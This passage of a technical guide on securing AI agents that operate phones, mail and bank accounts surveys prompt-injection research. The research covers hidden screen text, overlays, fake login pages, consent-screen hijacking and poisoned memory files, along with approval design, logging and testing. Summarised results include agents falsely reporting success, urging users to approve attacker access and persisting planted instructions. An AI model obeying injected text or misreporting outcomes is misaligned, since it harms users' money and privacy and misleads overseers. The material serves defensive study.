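| Built-in assistant | Whatever the phone maker allows | Operate apps, in some cases out of the user's sight | Mostly the phone maker's own rules |
| Android's Computer Control | The approved apps, on a virtual display | Tap, swipe and type in those apps | The user approves the apps and can take over |
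| Functions offered by apps | The results the functions return | Only what the functions do | The app's developer chooses the functions, and the agent needs permission to call them |

The accessibility and debugging switches are far too coarse for the invoice task. A user who turns on accessibility so that an agent can read one email also gives the agent access to the chat, photo and banking apps.

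### The Huazhong study

In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) from Huazhong University of Science and Technology tested how easily a malicious app can interfere with phone agents. They sorted these agents into three classes: system-level assistants from phone makers, third-party agents that run as ordinary apps, and frameworks that control the phone from a computer. They tested five frameworks, all using GPT-4o, and four unnamed commercial agents. In their scenario, the user has installed a harmless-looking app and may have let it draw over other apps.

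The study lists 11 ways to attack a phone agent. The last column below counts the agents that each attack affected, excluding agents to which the attack did not apply.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Types a harmful request, for example disguised as an emergency | 5 of 9 |
| Glitch tokens | Adds malformed strings that confuse the model | 5 of 9 |
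| Forged buttons | Draws a fake "Send" button or search box near the real one | 6 of 9 |
| Forged app icons | Installs an app with a familiar name and icon | 3 of 7 |
| Altered element tree | Adds a window that changes the list of screen elements | 7 of 9 |
| Injection on the screen | Displays text with instructions for the agent | 6 of 9 |
| Transparent overlay | Catches the agent's tap with an invisible window | 7 of 9 |
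| Pop-up | Opens a window just before the agent taps | 7 of 9 |
| Forged package name | Gives a fake app the internal name of a real one | 4 of 7 |
| Forged deep link | Intercepts a link that should open a page in another app | 4 of 7 |
| Log leakage | Reads private data that the agent writes to the system log | 3 of 9 |

On average, the agents were vulnerable to 6.3 of the 11 attacks. This average counts a stalled task the same as a stolen password, so it is a poor measure of the likely harm. Altering the element tree, for instance, mostly just stopped the agent from finishing its task. The test of forged package names also heavily favored the attacker, because Wu and colleagues first replaced the real apps with the fake ones.

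One commercial agent, "Agent-D", could work from either screenshots or the element tree. When it used screenshots, it followed injected text in 8 of 10 trials, and altering the tree affected it in only 2. When it used the tree, injected text never worked, but altering the tree worked in 9 of 10 trials. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents should check one source against the other. An attacker would then have to make the screenshot and the tree agree, but an attack in text that legitimately appears in both, such as an email, would still get through.

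They also tried to repair one of the frameworks, Mobile-Agent-v2, by making it check the screen again before each action and compare the action with the screen elements and the user's instruction. Transparent overlays and pop-ups, which had always worked, now always failed. Injected screen text succeeded in 2 of 10 trials, down from all 10. They did not adapt the attacks to the new defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

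Before the repair, the researchers had combined several attacks on the same framework. The agent was supposed to make a bank transfer and had the user's bank password in its memory. An invisible window redirected the agent's tap to the attacker's page, where injected text got it to enter the password. Keeping the password out of the agent's memory would have prevented this theft, no matter how well the other attacks worked.

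### Screen text that people cannot see

Zhang and colleagues showed in July 2026 that a person watching an agent cannot be relied on to notice text injected on the screen. They studied five open-source agents that use debugging connections, again with a malicious app on the phone. The app drew a sentence over the screen at 2 to 20 per cent opacity. According to earlier research cited in the paper, people generally cannot see text below about 5 per cent opacity.

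GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read the sentence "This is a line of text" at 2 per cent opacity in all 20 trials. AutoGLM-Phone, the weakest of the six models, read it in 18. The experiment did not test whether the models would obey an instruction shown at the same opacity. Better resistance to injection could stop a model from acting on faint text that it reads perfectly.

A second method uses the phone's rounded corners. A screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes pixels that the curved edge of the display hides. For a corner of radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y from the top edge has the width

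```
w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)
```

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels. At y = 12, the strip is about 77 pixels wide, enough for a few small words. All five agents read the text the researchers put there.

The planted paragraph in the invoice was white text on a white background, so an agent that works only from screenshots could not read it, but an agent that reads the element tree could. An attacker could reach both kinds of agent by making the letters very slightly grey. This would take only an email, with no malicious app on the phone. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar attack, in which the attacker hides instructions in the colours of an image and sends it through a messaging app. They found that models can read such images, but did not report a complete attack through a messaging service.

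Their other attacks exploited the software around the model:

- **Altered screenshots.** Four of the agents saved each screenshot in shared storage before copying it to the computer. In the 50 to 500 milliseconds between these steps, the malicious app could replace it. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four.
- **Intercepted typing.** Three agents sent some or all of their text through a system broadcast that any app could receive without special permission.
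- **Fake login page.** When the agent opened WeChat, the malicious app covered it with an imitation. Every agent entered the user's login details there.
- **Commands on the computer.** Four agents inserted text from the model into a command line without making it safe. Text on the phone's screen could therefore run a program on the user's computer.

The researchers combined these weaknesses in a demonstration against one agent, AppAgent. Faint text first made the agent wait three seconds, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the next screenshot. The altered screenshot then led the agent to type text that ran a harmless command on the computer. A single demonstration does not establish how often the model would obey such hidden text.

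Most of the software flaws have ordinary fixes. One of the five agents already sent screenshots straight to the computer, so attackers had no stored file to alter. Developers can also send text to a single app and pass it to commands as plain data. Faint text is harder to counter. Raising a screenshot's contrast may expose it or wash it out, and an agent can mask the corners, but Zhang and colleagues consider both partial fixes.

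The harness should decide whether an action needs the user's approval, based on the action itself. The model should not decide this from what is on the screen, because an attacker can make a payment look routine.

### Doubao and the Aura design

Doubao Mobile Assistant, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is built into the phone and does not need a debugging connection. In *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that its permissions let it read the display, inject taps and run other apps on a virtual display. One permission is meant for capturing protected screens, but in their tests an app's secure setting still blocked the assistant's screenshots.

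The assistant opened fake copies of WeChat and Gmail. When asked to check a recent email, it followed a link in a phishing message. The link did not open in the mail app, so the assistant copied the address into a browser. But it refused to delete mail or transfer money, and it did not work with some banking and messaging apps. These limits would protect the user from the invoice attack but also prevent the agent from paying the plumber.

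In another test, a malicious app with overlay and accessibility permissions waited until the assistant opened Gmail on its virtual display. The app then showed a false "Network Lag Detected" notice there, and the assistant pressed its button. The notice never appeared on the phone's main display, so a user looking at the phone would have seen nothing wrong.

Zou and colleagues propose replacing screen automation with a design called Aura. It has a system agent that makes plans, an agent inside each app that carries them out, and a trusted part of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, that checks everything passing between them. The invoice task would work roughly as follows:

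1. The system agent divides the request into a mail step and a payment step. It cannot operate either app itself.
2. The kernel checks the signed identity of each app's agent. The identity includes S, the largest set of permissions that agent may ever have. If a step needs the permissions P, it can proceed only if P ⊆ S.
3. The mail app's agent returns the amount due. The kernel marks this value as tainted because it came from outside, and anything computed from it gets the same mark.
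4. The payment is on a list of critical actions. A tainted value cannot enter such an action until the user approves it on a confirmation card.
5. A separate model checks whether the payment fits the user's request. If the app's agent contacts a server, the kernel also checks that the server is on that agent's signed list.

The taint marks resemble the labels in Fides and have the same problem with forged invoices. If the user approves the attacker's account number, the kernel removes the mark and treats the number as trusted.

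The researchers compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from an existing benchmark:

| System | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Average time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Standard | 26 of 35 | 19 of 45 | 441 s |
| Doubao Pro | 27 of 35 | 18 of 45 | 513 s |
| Aura | 33 of 35 | 2 of 45 | 69 s |

The comparison with Doubao is weak evidence for Aura's security design. Aura used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and ran on a simulated phone with imitation app functions, while Doubao had to operate real apps. The experiment does not separate the effect of Aura's kernel from these advantages. Only ten of the harmful tasks involved indirect prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten, so Aura's lead came from other tasks, such as requests to share private information or endorse hate speech.

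The difference in speed is easier to explain, since Aura did not have to take, upload and interpret a screenshot after every tap. Functions also returned a clear success or failure, whereas both versions of Doubao reported that they had sent a text message from a phone without a SIM card, even though the screen showed an error.

### App Functions, Computer Control and App Intents

Google is building both approaches into Android. The Android Developers Blog (2026) presented AppFunctions in February as an early-stage way for apps to offer data and actions to assistants such as Gemini. They work like MCP tools but run on the phone. A caller needs a special permission to find and run them, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*. In May, Google was still testing the connection with Gemini privately. Developers can apply for a preview programme to test and publish their own functions.

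Computer Control lets an assistant operate apps that offer it no functions to call. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes it as an upcoming interface, available only to assistants preinstalled by the phone maker. An EU order on rival assistants may affect that restriction. The assistant first asks the user for permission to automate particular apps. Android then runs those apps on a virtual device, where the assistant can capture the screen, tap, swipe and type, as Google's *Android Computer Control* describes.

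This is a considerable improvement on an accessibility service. The user can approve the mail app without approving the banking app, and a private message that appears on the main display should stay out of the assistant's screenshots. But the Doubao test showed that a virtual display can also hide an attack from the user. The developer utzcoz (2026) writes in *android intelligent os core modules* that Android's source code provides for a live view of the virtual display, but this helps only if the user watches it, and it would not reveal faint text.

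Google suggests that the assistant hand control back to the user to confirm a transaction, and the user can also ask to take over. The documentation describes this handoff as something the assistant can do, so developers should not assume that Android itself stops every payment.

Google's consumer guidance, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns against using screen automation for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information. It tells users not to type passwords or payment details into the chat, and to take control and enter them in the app if it needs them. Paying a plumber from a private mailbox is therefore outside the recommended uses, even though the software might be able to do it.

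Apple's App Intents are similar to App Functions. A developer describes an action in code, with named parameters such as a payee and an amount, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can run it. The developer can require the user to confirm the action, unlock the phone first, or both. Neither requirement applies automatically to every action, so an app that omits them may offer a payment with little protection.

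iPhones give ordinary apps no general way to tap in other apps. An outside agent therefore cannot fall back on screen automation if the bank offers no suitable action. The restriction also removes some attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that iPhone apps cannot draw over one another as Android apps can, so their results do not carry over to Apple's system.

### What GSMA's TS.47 requires

Phone makers also have an industry specification, TS.47, from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. The latest version is 2.0, GSMA's *AI Mobile Device Requirements Specification* (2023). Its security requirements are essentially the same as in version 1.0, GSMA's *AI Mobile Device Requirements Specification* (2021), which GSMA labelled non-binding. Much of the document concerns processing speed, face recognition and photography. The requirements most relevant to agents are these:

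- AI applications that process personal data must be off by default, unless all the processing takes place on the device.
- Personal data may leave the device for processing only if the user has explicitly agreed or the law provides another basis.
- An authenticated user must control or authorise the device's autonomous operations.
- Switches must really turn functions off, and manufacturers must not use designs that manipulate the user's choice.
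- The device must encrypt stored data and keep the keys in a secured environment.

The specification recommends, but does not require, protecting the AI models against attack. Its short chapter on AI agents is "informative", which means that phone makers do not have to follow it. The chapter describes agents as programs that learn by trial and error and calls for protection from "external threats" without specifying any. The document does not mention prompt injection.

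For the invoice task, the rule on autonomous operations is the most useful but ambiguous. One phone maker could ask the user to confirm the payee and amount, while another could treat the original request to pay the bill as enough authorisation. Only the first approach would give the user a chance to stop a payment to the attacker.

GSMA's companion document to TS.47, *Draft Compliance Test Specification for AI Mobile Device*, provides for audits with access to source code. Auditors could find a missing confirmation step, but the phone could fail for it only if TS.47 clearly required one. The ITU is working on a standard specifically for phone agents, *Requirements and evaluation methods of Smart phone artificial intelligence agents* (2025), which became a draft new Recommendation in October 2025.

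### Paying the invoice by screen or by function

Suppose that the mail app offers a function to search messages by sender and the bank offers one to pay a saved payee. The agent could use these functions or operate both apps through their screens:

| Part of the task | Screen automation | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the invoice | The agent sees the inbox, including unrelated subject lines | The harness can limit the search to the plumber's address |
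| Reading it | Visible text reaches the model, and so may faint text | The planted paragraph reaches the model if the function returns the whole mail |
| Paying | The harness sees taps and typed text | The harness sees the payee and amount before the payment |
| Checking the result | The model interprets the next screen | The bank's function returns success or failure |
| Choosing the app | A fake app or login page may deceive the agent | The operating system can verify which app provides the function |

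The main argument for using functions instead of screen automation is that the harness can apply the invoice policy directly. With screen automation, the harness would first have to work out what a tap at certain coordinates will do, and another app might change the screen before the tap arrives.

However, functions do not prevent prompt injection or tool poisoning. A badly designed function can also be too powerful. For example, a payment function that accepts any account number is hardly safer than a payment screen, unless the harness or the bank restricts it.

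Screen automation works with existing apps, so the mail app's developer and the bank do not have to write any code for the agent. This matters because they may not want to. Zou and colleagues point out that large apps earn money from recommendations and advertisements, which users skip when an agent does the work. Screen automation also lets the user take over halfway through a task and continue in the familiar app.

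The case for functions is much stronger for payments, because a mistake is costly and the bank can check exact values. If the bank offers no function, the agent could prepare everything else and let the user enter the amount and choose the saved payee on the payment screen. Screen automation is easier to justify for tasks such as comparing plumbers' prices, where the agent doesn't need access to the user's mailbox or bank.

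## User approval, logs and recovery

Whichever way the agent pays, the software can't resolve every question about a payment. Under the invoice policy, for example, the harness asks the user before it pays £290. The plumber may have found a second leak, or an attacker may have changed the figure, and the user can phone the plumber to check.

### Which actions should wait

An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work, so the harness should ask only where its fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call. Four kinds of action are good candidates:

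- irreversible actions, such as a bank transfer or the permanent deletion of mail;
- costly actions, above a limit the user has set;
- outward-facing actions, such as writing to a new contact or posting in public;
- actions that extend access, such as adding a payee, forwarding mail automatically or connecting another app to the account.

The last kind is easy to overlook because nothing seems to happen at first, but a forwarding rule keeps sending mail to the attacker long after the agent has finished.

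### What the approval screen must show

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the £290. A bad approval screen might look like this:

```
Your assistant would like to continue.

"I found the plumber's invoice and checked the details.
Approve to finish paying your bill."

[ Approve ]    [ Always approve ]
```

The model wrote the description after reading the attacker's mail, so it may not match the call. It also gives the user no amount or payee to check. A better screen would be:

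```
PAY £290.00 TO THE PLUMBER
Account      saved by you, ending 4471
You asked    "find the plumber's invoice in my mailbox and pay it"
Your quote   £120.00. This payment is £170.00 more.
Source       amount taken from a mail you have not confirmed
Undo         the bank may be unable to return the money

[ Don't pay ]    [ View mail ]    [ Pay £290.00 ]
```

The harness fills in this screen from the call it is about to run and from what the user entered earlier. None of the text comes from the model. After approval, the harness must run exactly that call. European payment rules similarly require that the code a payer enters be tied to the amount and payee on the screen, and that it become invalid if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that many agent systems lack this link. In four of the eight systems they could measure, the action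 could change after approval.

They also measured the effect of generating the approval screen from the actual call instead of the agent's description, using 15 language models rather than people as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of attacks when they saw only the description and 98 per cent when they saw the call. In one attack, the agent tried to send a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved this when shown the description, which left out the blind copy, and all 15 refused it when shown the call. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless calls, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

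Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did test people. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but an injected note gets the agent to put the raw invoice rows in the attachment. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the screen shows how the agent made the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

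| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

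With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### When the agent clicks "Approve"

An approval screen is useless if the agent can answer it, and many services ask for consent on an ordinary web page. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) measured what happens when text on one page directs an agent to such a screen.

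Hossen built the agents on the open-source framework browser-use, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as the models, and ran them on a test server in June 2026. In one scenario, the user asks for a summary of a page about a billing export. The attacker has added a two-sentence note that presents an access review as a step to complete first. The review is a consent screen on another site, where an outside app requests access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending set-up tasks in a guide. The attacker's note supplies a webhook, an address where the service will send the account's billing events from then on. Neither note tells the agent to ignore its task.

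| Condition | Runs in which the access was granted |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 |
| Attack, with an instruction to the model that only the user's task can authorise access | 7 of 10 |
| Attack, with a check by the service | 0 of 70 |
| Same tasks, harmless page | 0 of 92 |
| The user's task names the access, with a check by the service | 73 of 73 |

The 73 successful attacks consisted of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. The agents approved access even though the consent screen displayed a permission code containing the word "privileged". Adding a request to review the details before approving made no difference.

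Hossen tested the instruction only with Haiku. On another version of the pages, whose code marked the attacker's note as untrusted, the same instruction reduced successful attacks from 10 of 10 to 1 of 10. A developer who tested only those pages would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effectiveness.

The check that worked is deterministic. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises, either a particular app and account or a particular webhook address, and it rejects any other request. In a further test, the user named one account and the page requested access to another. In all five Haiku runs, the agent submitted the wrong account and the service rejected it. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs and submitted nothing.

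The check did not make the agents harder to fool. They often retried, sending 103 requests in the 70 blocked runs. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent runs, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access review, which would complete the attack. In two others, it falsely reported that the approval had gone through.

The 73 out of 73 figure is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed on the web, because each scenario used a single prominent note, the test service required no login or second confirmation, and both models now have successors. With a less direct note in small print, Haiku approved access in 4 of 10 runs. The check also depends on a correct list, which the service must receive through a channel that web pages cannot influence. Until services offer this, the harness should stop at consent screens and ask the user in a window that the agent cannot operate.

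### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had an outside vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

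People did better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where they refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But half of all the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use, but they were working on a test project and had none of their own files to lose.

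Some users avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of these unrequested actions. When a model screened out routine requests first, people allowed 46 per cent. A third group set rules in advance, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then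 approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

### Automatic review and approving a plan

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced the same change for most other Claude apps in October. The company has an interest in showing that its product works without interruptions, but the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss for that reason.

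Automatic review misses some attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic improved it. In a separate test of injected instructions, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded with all permission checks switched off, so that test mostly measures the models' own resistance to attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

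Users can instead approve a plan once. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree more often about how to do a job. In either case, these rates don't measure how many malicious plans users would catch. Approving a plan protects the user only if the harness then enforces it, as in the plan-then-execute design.

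### A safeguard or the appearance of one

The Frontier Model Forum calls human oversight a "core safeguard" because a person can catch errors whatever their cause, including flawed reasoning, misunderstood instructions and prompt injection. A user may also have information that no software has, such as the price a plumber quoted over the phone.

The same brief warns that prompts that people click through may create an illusion of oversight. When several agents work in parallel, one person cannot realistically review everything they do. Frequent prompts also shift responsibility to users without giving them a real chance to exercise it. An attacker can exploit this by making the agent send many requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time even when the number of requests was limited.

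The measurements support the sceptics on routine prompts. They are much weaker evidence about rare prompts concerning the user's own money, because nobody in these studies had their own money at stake. Approval is therefore worth keeping for a few decisions that depend on something the user knows. It should not be the only barrier to a serious loss, so the £300 limit must apply even if the user clicks "Pay" without reading the prompt.

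### What to log

If a payment goes wrong, the user needs to know what the agent did and why. The harness is the natural place to record this because every tool call passes through it. An entry for the £290 payment might contain:

```
time       3 December, 10:42:07
task       "find the plumber's invoice in my mailbox and pay it"
in prompt  user's request; mail 8841 (untrusted)
call       pay(plumber.saved_account, 290.00)
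decision   ask, under rule 3; user refused at 10:43:15
shown      copy of the approval screen
result     not executed
```

Like a label in Fides, the entry covers every source in the prompt at that moment. Such an entry would have helped in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, where the logs looked normal. The copy of the screen also matters because, as *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out, a log may preserve the outcome of an approval without the evidence the person reviewed.

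The agent must not be able to edit the log, or an injected instruction could make it erase the traces, much as the patching agent deleted the firewall logs. The harness should send entries to a separate system that accepts additions but no changes. It can also chain them:

```
h(n) = H( entry(n), h(n−1) )
```

H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An attacker who could rewrite the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so the harness should also sign the fingerprints with a key the agent cannot access. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that stores a signed record before each action takes effect, so a crash cannot leave an action without a record. A signed record can still be false. Janus does not check whether the model described a request correctly, and in tests on loan applications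 it paid out several loans whose amounts the model had understated.

Detailed logs are also a privacy risk. A log with the full text of everything the agent reads becomes a second copy of the mailbox, often with weaker protection. The harness can store message numbers and fingerprints instead, but then an attacker who deletes the original mail also destroys the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text only for sessions in which the agent paid, sent or deleted something, and to erase it after a few weeks.

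### Stopping the agent and undoing its actions

Summer Yue's commands to stop only added text to the model's input. A stop button has to work in the harness, which should block all further tool calls, cancel pending ones and shut down any programs the agent has started. The harness can also stop the agent automatically. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

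The user then has to withdraw the agent's access at the mail provider and the bank, because deleting the app may leave its tokens valid. Some services can cancel a refresh token but not an access token already in use, which is another reason to keep access tokens short-lived. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, warns that removing one permission may leave the same data accessible through another. The user should therefore check that the agent can no longer read the mailbox.

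Cancelling the agent's token does not cancel access that the agent gave to others. The apps and webhooks in Hossen's experiment would keep their access, and a mail-forwarding rule would keep forwarding mail. The log should list all access the agent has granted so that the user can revoke it.

Developers can make many actions easier to undo. They can move deleted mail to a recoverable folder, hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, and delay payments until the next morning. For coding agents, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer that examines a command's observed effects before the system keeps the result. This works for changes to files, which the system can roll back, but not for sent emails or completed bank transfers.

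### Instructions planted in memory

Even after these steps, the attacker can influence the agent again if it has stored the attacker's text. Many agents keep notes about the user and their projects in files that they read in later sessions. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) tested what happens when such a file already contains a malicious instruction.

The University of Washington researchers created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions. The first told the agent to add code that prints the user's private login key, the second to install a software package with known flaws, and the third to recommend a certain credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, with ten trials for each combination. A longer version added a second session on an unrelated task and a third session similar to the first. The last column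 below gives the average share of these longer sequences that ended with the instruction still in the files.

| System and model | Prints the key | Installs the package | Recommends the card | Instruction remains after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
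| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

The three attacks used different files, so the columns do not show which goal is inherently easiest. More importantly, resisting an instruction and removing it are separate abilities. Opus never printed the key, but it left that instruction in place every time. It usually recognised the credit-card rule as an injection and offered to delete it, but left the decision to the user. A weaker model that later opened the same files could still obey the instructions left in them. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but in one case it copied the instruction into a file that loads automatically in every session.

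An attack can also spread beyond the memory files. In the longer test, Haiku printed the key in 60 per cent of first sessions and in all of the final ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the code Haiku had written in the first session, which made the same code look normal later.

The study began with the instruction already in place. In early attempts, the researchers struggled to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory. An attacker could instead publish a configuration file and wait for users to copy it. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, traces an injected instruction from first exposure through storage to later decisions.

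Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicitly reviewing changes to important memory files and running stricter checks at the start of each session. The harness should also record the source of every stored note. If the invoice mail turns out to be malicious, the user can then find and delete everything the agent saved after reading it, including notes it copied elsewhere. If the sources are missing, restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack is safer, even though a few legitimate notes will be lost. The user should also check the files the agent has written since the attack and start a new session, because the old session's prompt still contains the attacker's text.

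## Testing resistance to injection

Before releasing an agent, a developer can estimate how often injected instructions will get past its defences. A tester gives the agent ordinary tasks, plants hostile text in what it reads, and records how often the attacker's goal is achieved. The result depends heavily on which attacks the tester tries and what the test software counts as a success.

### Setting up the test

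The tester first writes down what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. Against the invoice agent, the attacker might be able to send the user one email but not see the user's request or the rest of the mailbox, and might want copies of the bank's messages. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) distinguishes a static attacker, who knows the agent's tools but not its defences, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defences and writes the attack to get around them. Testers should normally assume an adaptive attacker, because anyone can sign up for a consumer agent and experiment on their own account.

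Next, the tester sets up a test mailbox and a simulated bank and prepares several runs:

| Test run | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| An ordinary invoice | Can the agent do the job? |
| The same invoice with a hostile paragraph added | Does the attack work, and does the plumber still get paid? |
| An honest invoice that asks the payer to quote its number | Does the agent or a filter refuse legitimate mail? |
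| A direct request from the user to do what the attacker wants | Is the agent capable of the attacker's task? |

The last run checks whether the agent can find and forward the bank's mail when its own user asks. If it can't, a failed attack is not evidence that the agent resisted the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check of this kind in the AgentDojo benchmark.

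The injected text must also leave the user's task possible to complete. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found a bill-paying test in AgentDojo where the injection overwrote the items and amounts on the bill, so no agent could have paid it correctly, however well it resisted the attack.

The tester then calculates four rates:

```
completion without attack = clean tasks completed / clean tasks
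completion under attack   = attacked tasks completed / attacked tasks
attack success rate       = attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is met / attacked tasks
false refusal rate        = harmless tasks refused / harmless tasks
```

The attack success rate is misleading on its own, because an agent that does nothing never obeys an attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a test of CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, in which CaMeL let no attacks succeed but also completed no tasks with any model. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. Measuring task completion under attack reveals a different problem. If the agent abandons an invoice whenever it notices an injection, anyone who can plant text in the plumber's mail can keep the plumber from getting paid.

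The test software should read all these results from the state of the test system. It can do this by comparing the bank's ledger, the outbox and the mail settings before and after each run. The agent's final message is poor evidence. In Shaw's tests of GPT-5.6 Terra without a defence, one attack succeeded, and the agent reported only that it had finished the user's task. A model that judges the outcome from the transcript may also be wrong, because text that misleads the agent may mislead the judge. Some attackers' goals, such as making the agent give the user a false summary, do not change the system's state, so the tester needs a model or a person to judge whether they were achieved.

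### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set the pattern for most later tests. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for four simulated environments, and paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
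| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One banking test pairs a user's request to pay a bill stored in a text file with an attacker's goal of sending as much money as possible to another account. After the run, a short function for each task and goal inspects the environment. According to *SecOPD* (2026), a later version of the benchmark has 949 pairs because the office environment has grown to 560.

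The original results are now mainly of historical interest, but one shows how sensitive such tests are to wording. An injected message that used the correct names for the user and the model succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases against GPT-4o. The rate fell to 23.7 per cent when the message used the wrong name for the model, so a tester who used only that wording would have underestimated the agent's vulnerability by about half.

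Scoring rules can distort the other rates too. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must send a colleague a summary of an article. The task counts as completed only if the colleague's inbox gains exactly one message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected such rules and the overwritten content, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9 to 72.2 per cent with no change to the agent.

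### LivePI

A simulated mailbox can leave out details that matter in a real one, such as how the harness labels an incoming message. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) therefore installed OpenClaw on a rented server with a web browser, a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, and working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. They prepared 169 attacks with five goals: stealing wallet details, switching off the firewall, running an untrusted program, forwarding a summary of private mail, and transferring cryptocurrency.

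A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Where an attack should have had a concrete effect, the researchers also checked the sent mail, transaction records or security settings. They ran all the attacks on five models:

| Where the attacker's text was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
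| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web note | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The way OpenClaw labelled messages explains the group-chat result. It put messages from every member of a group into the prompt with the role "user", while it gave tool results a separate role. The models therefore received a stranger's message labelled as if it came from the agent's owner, even when the stranger had no permission to message the agent privately.

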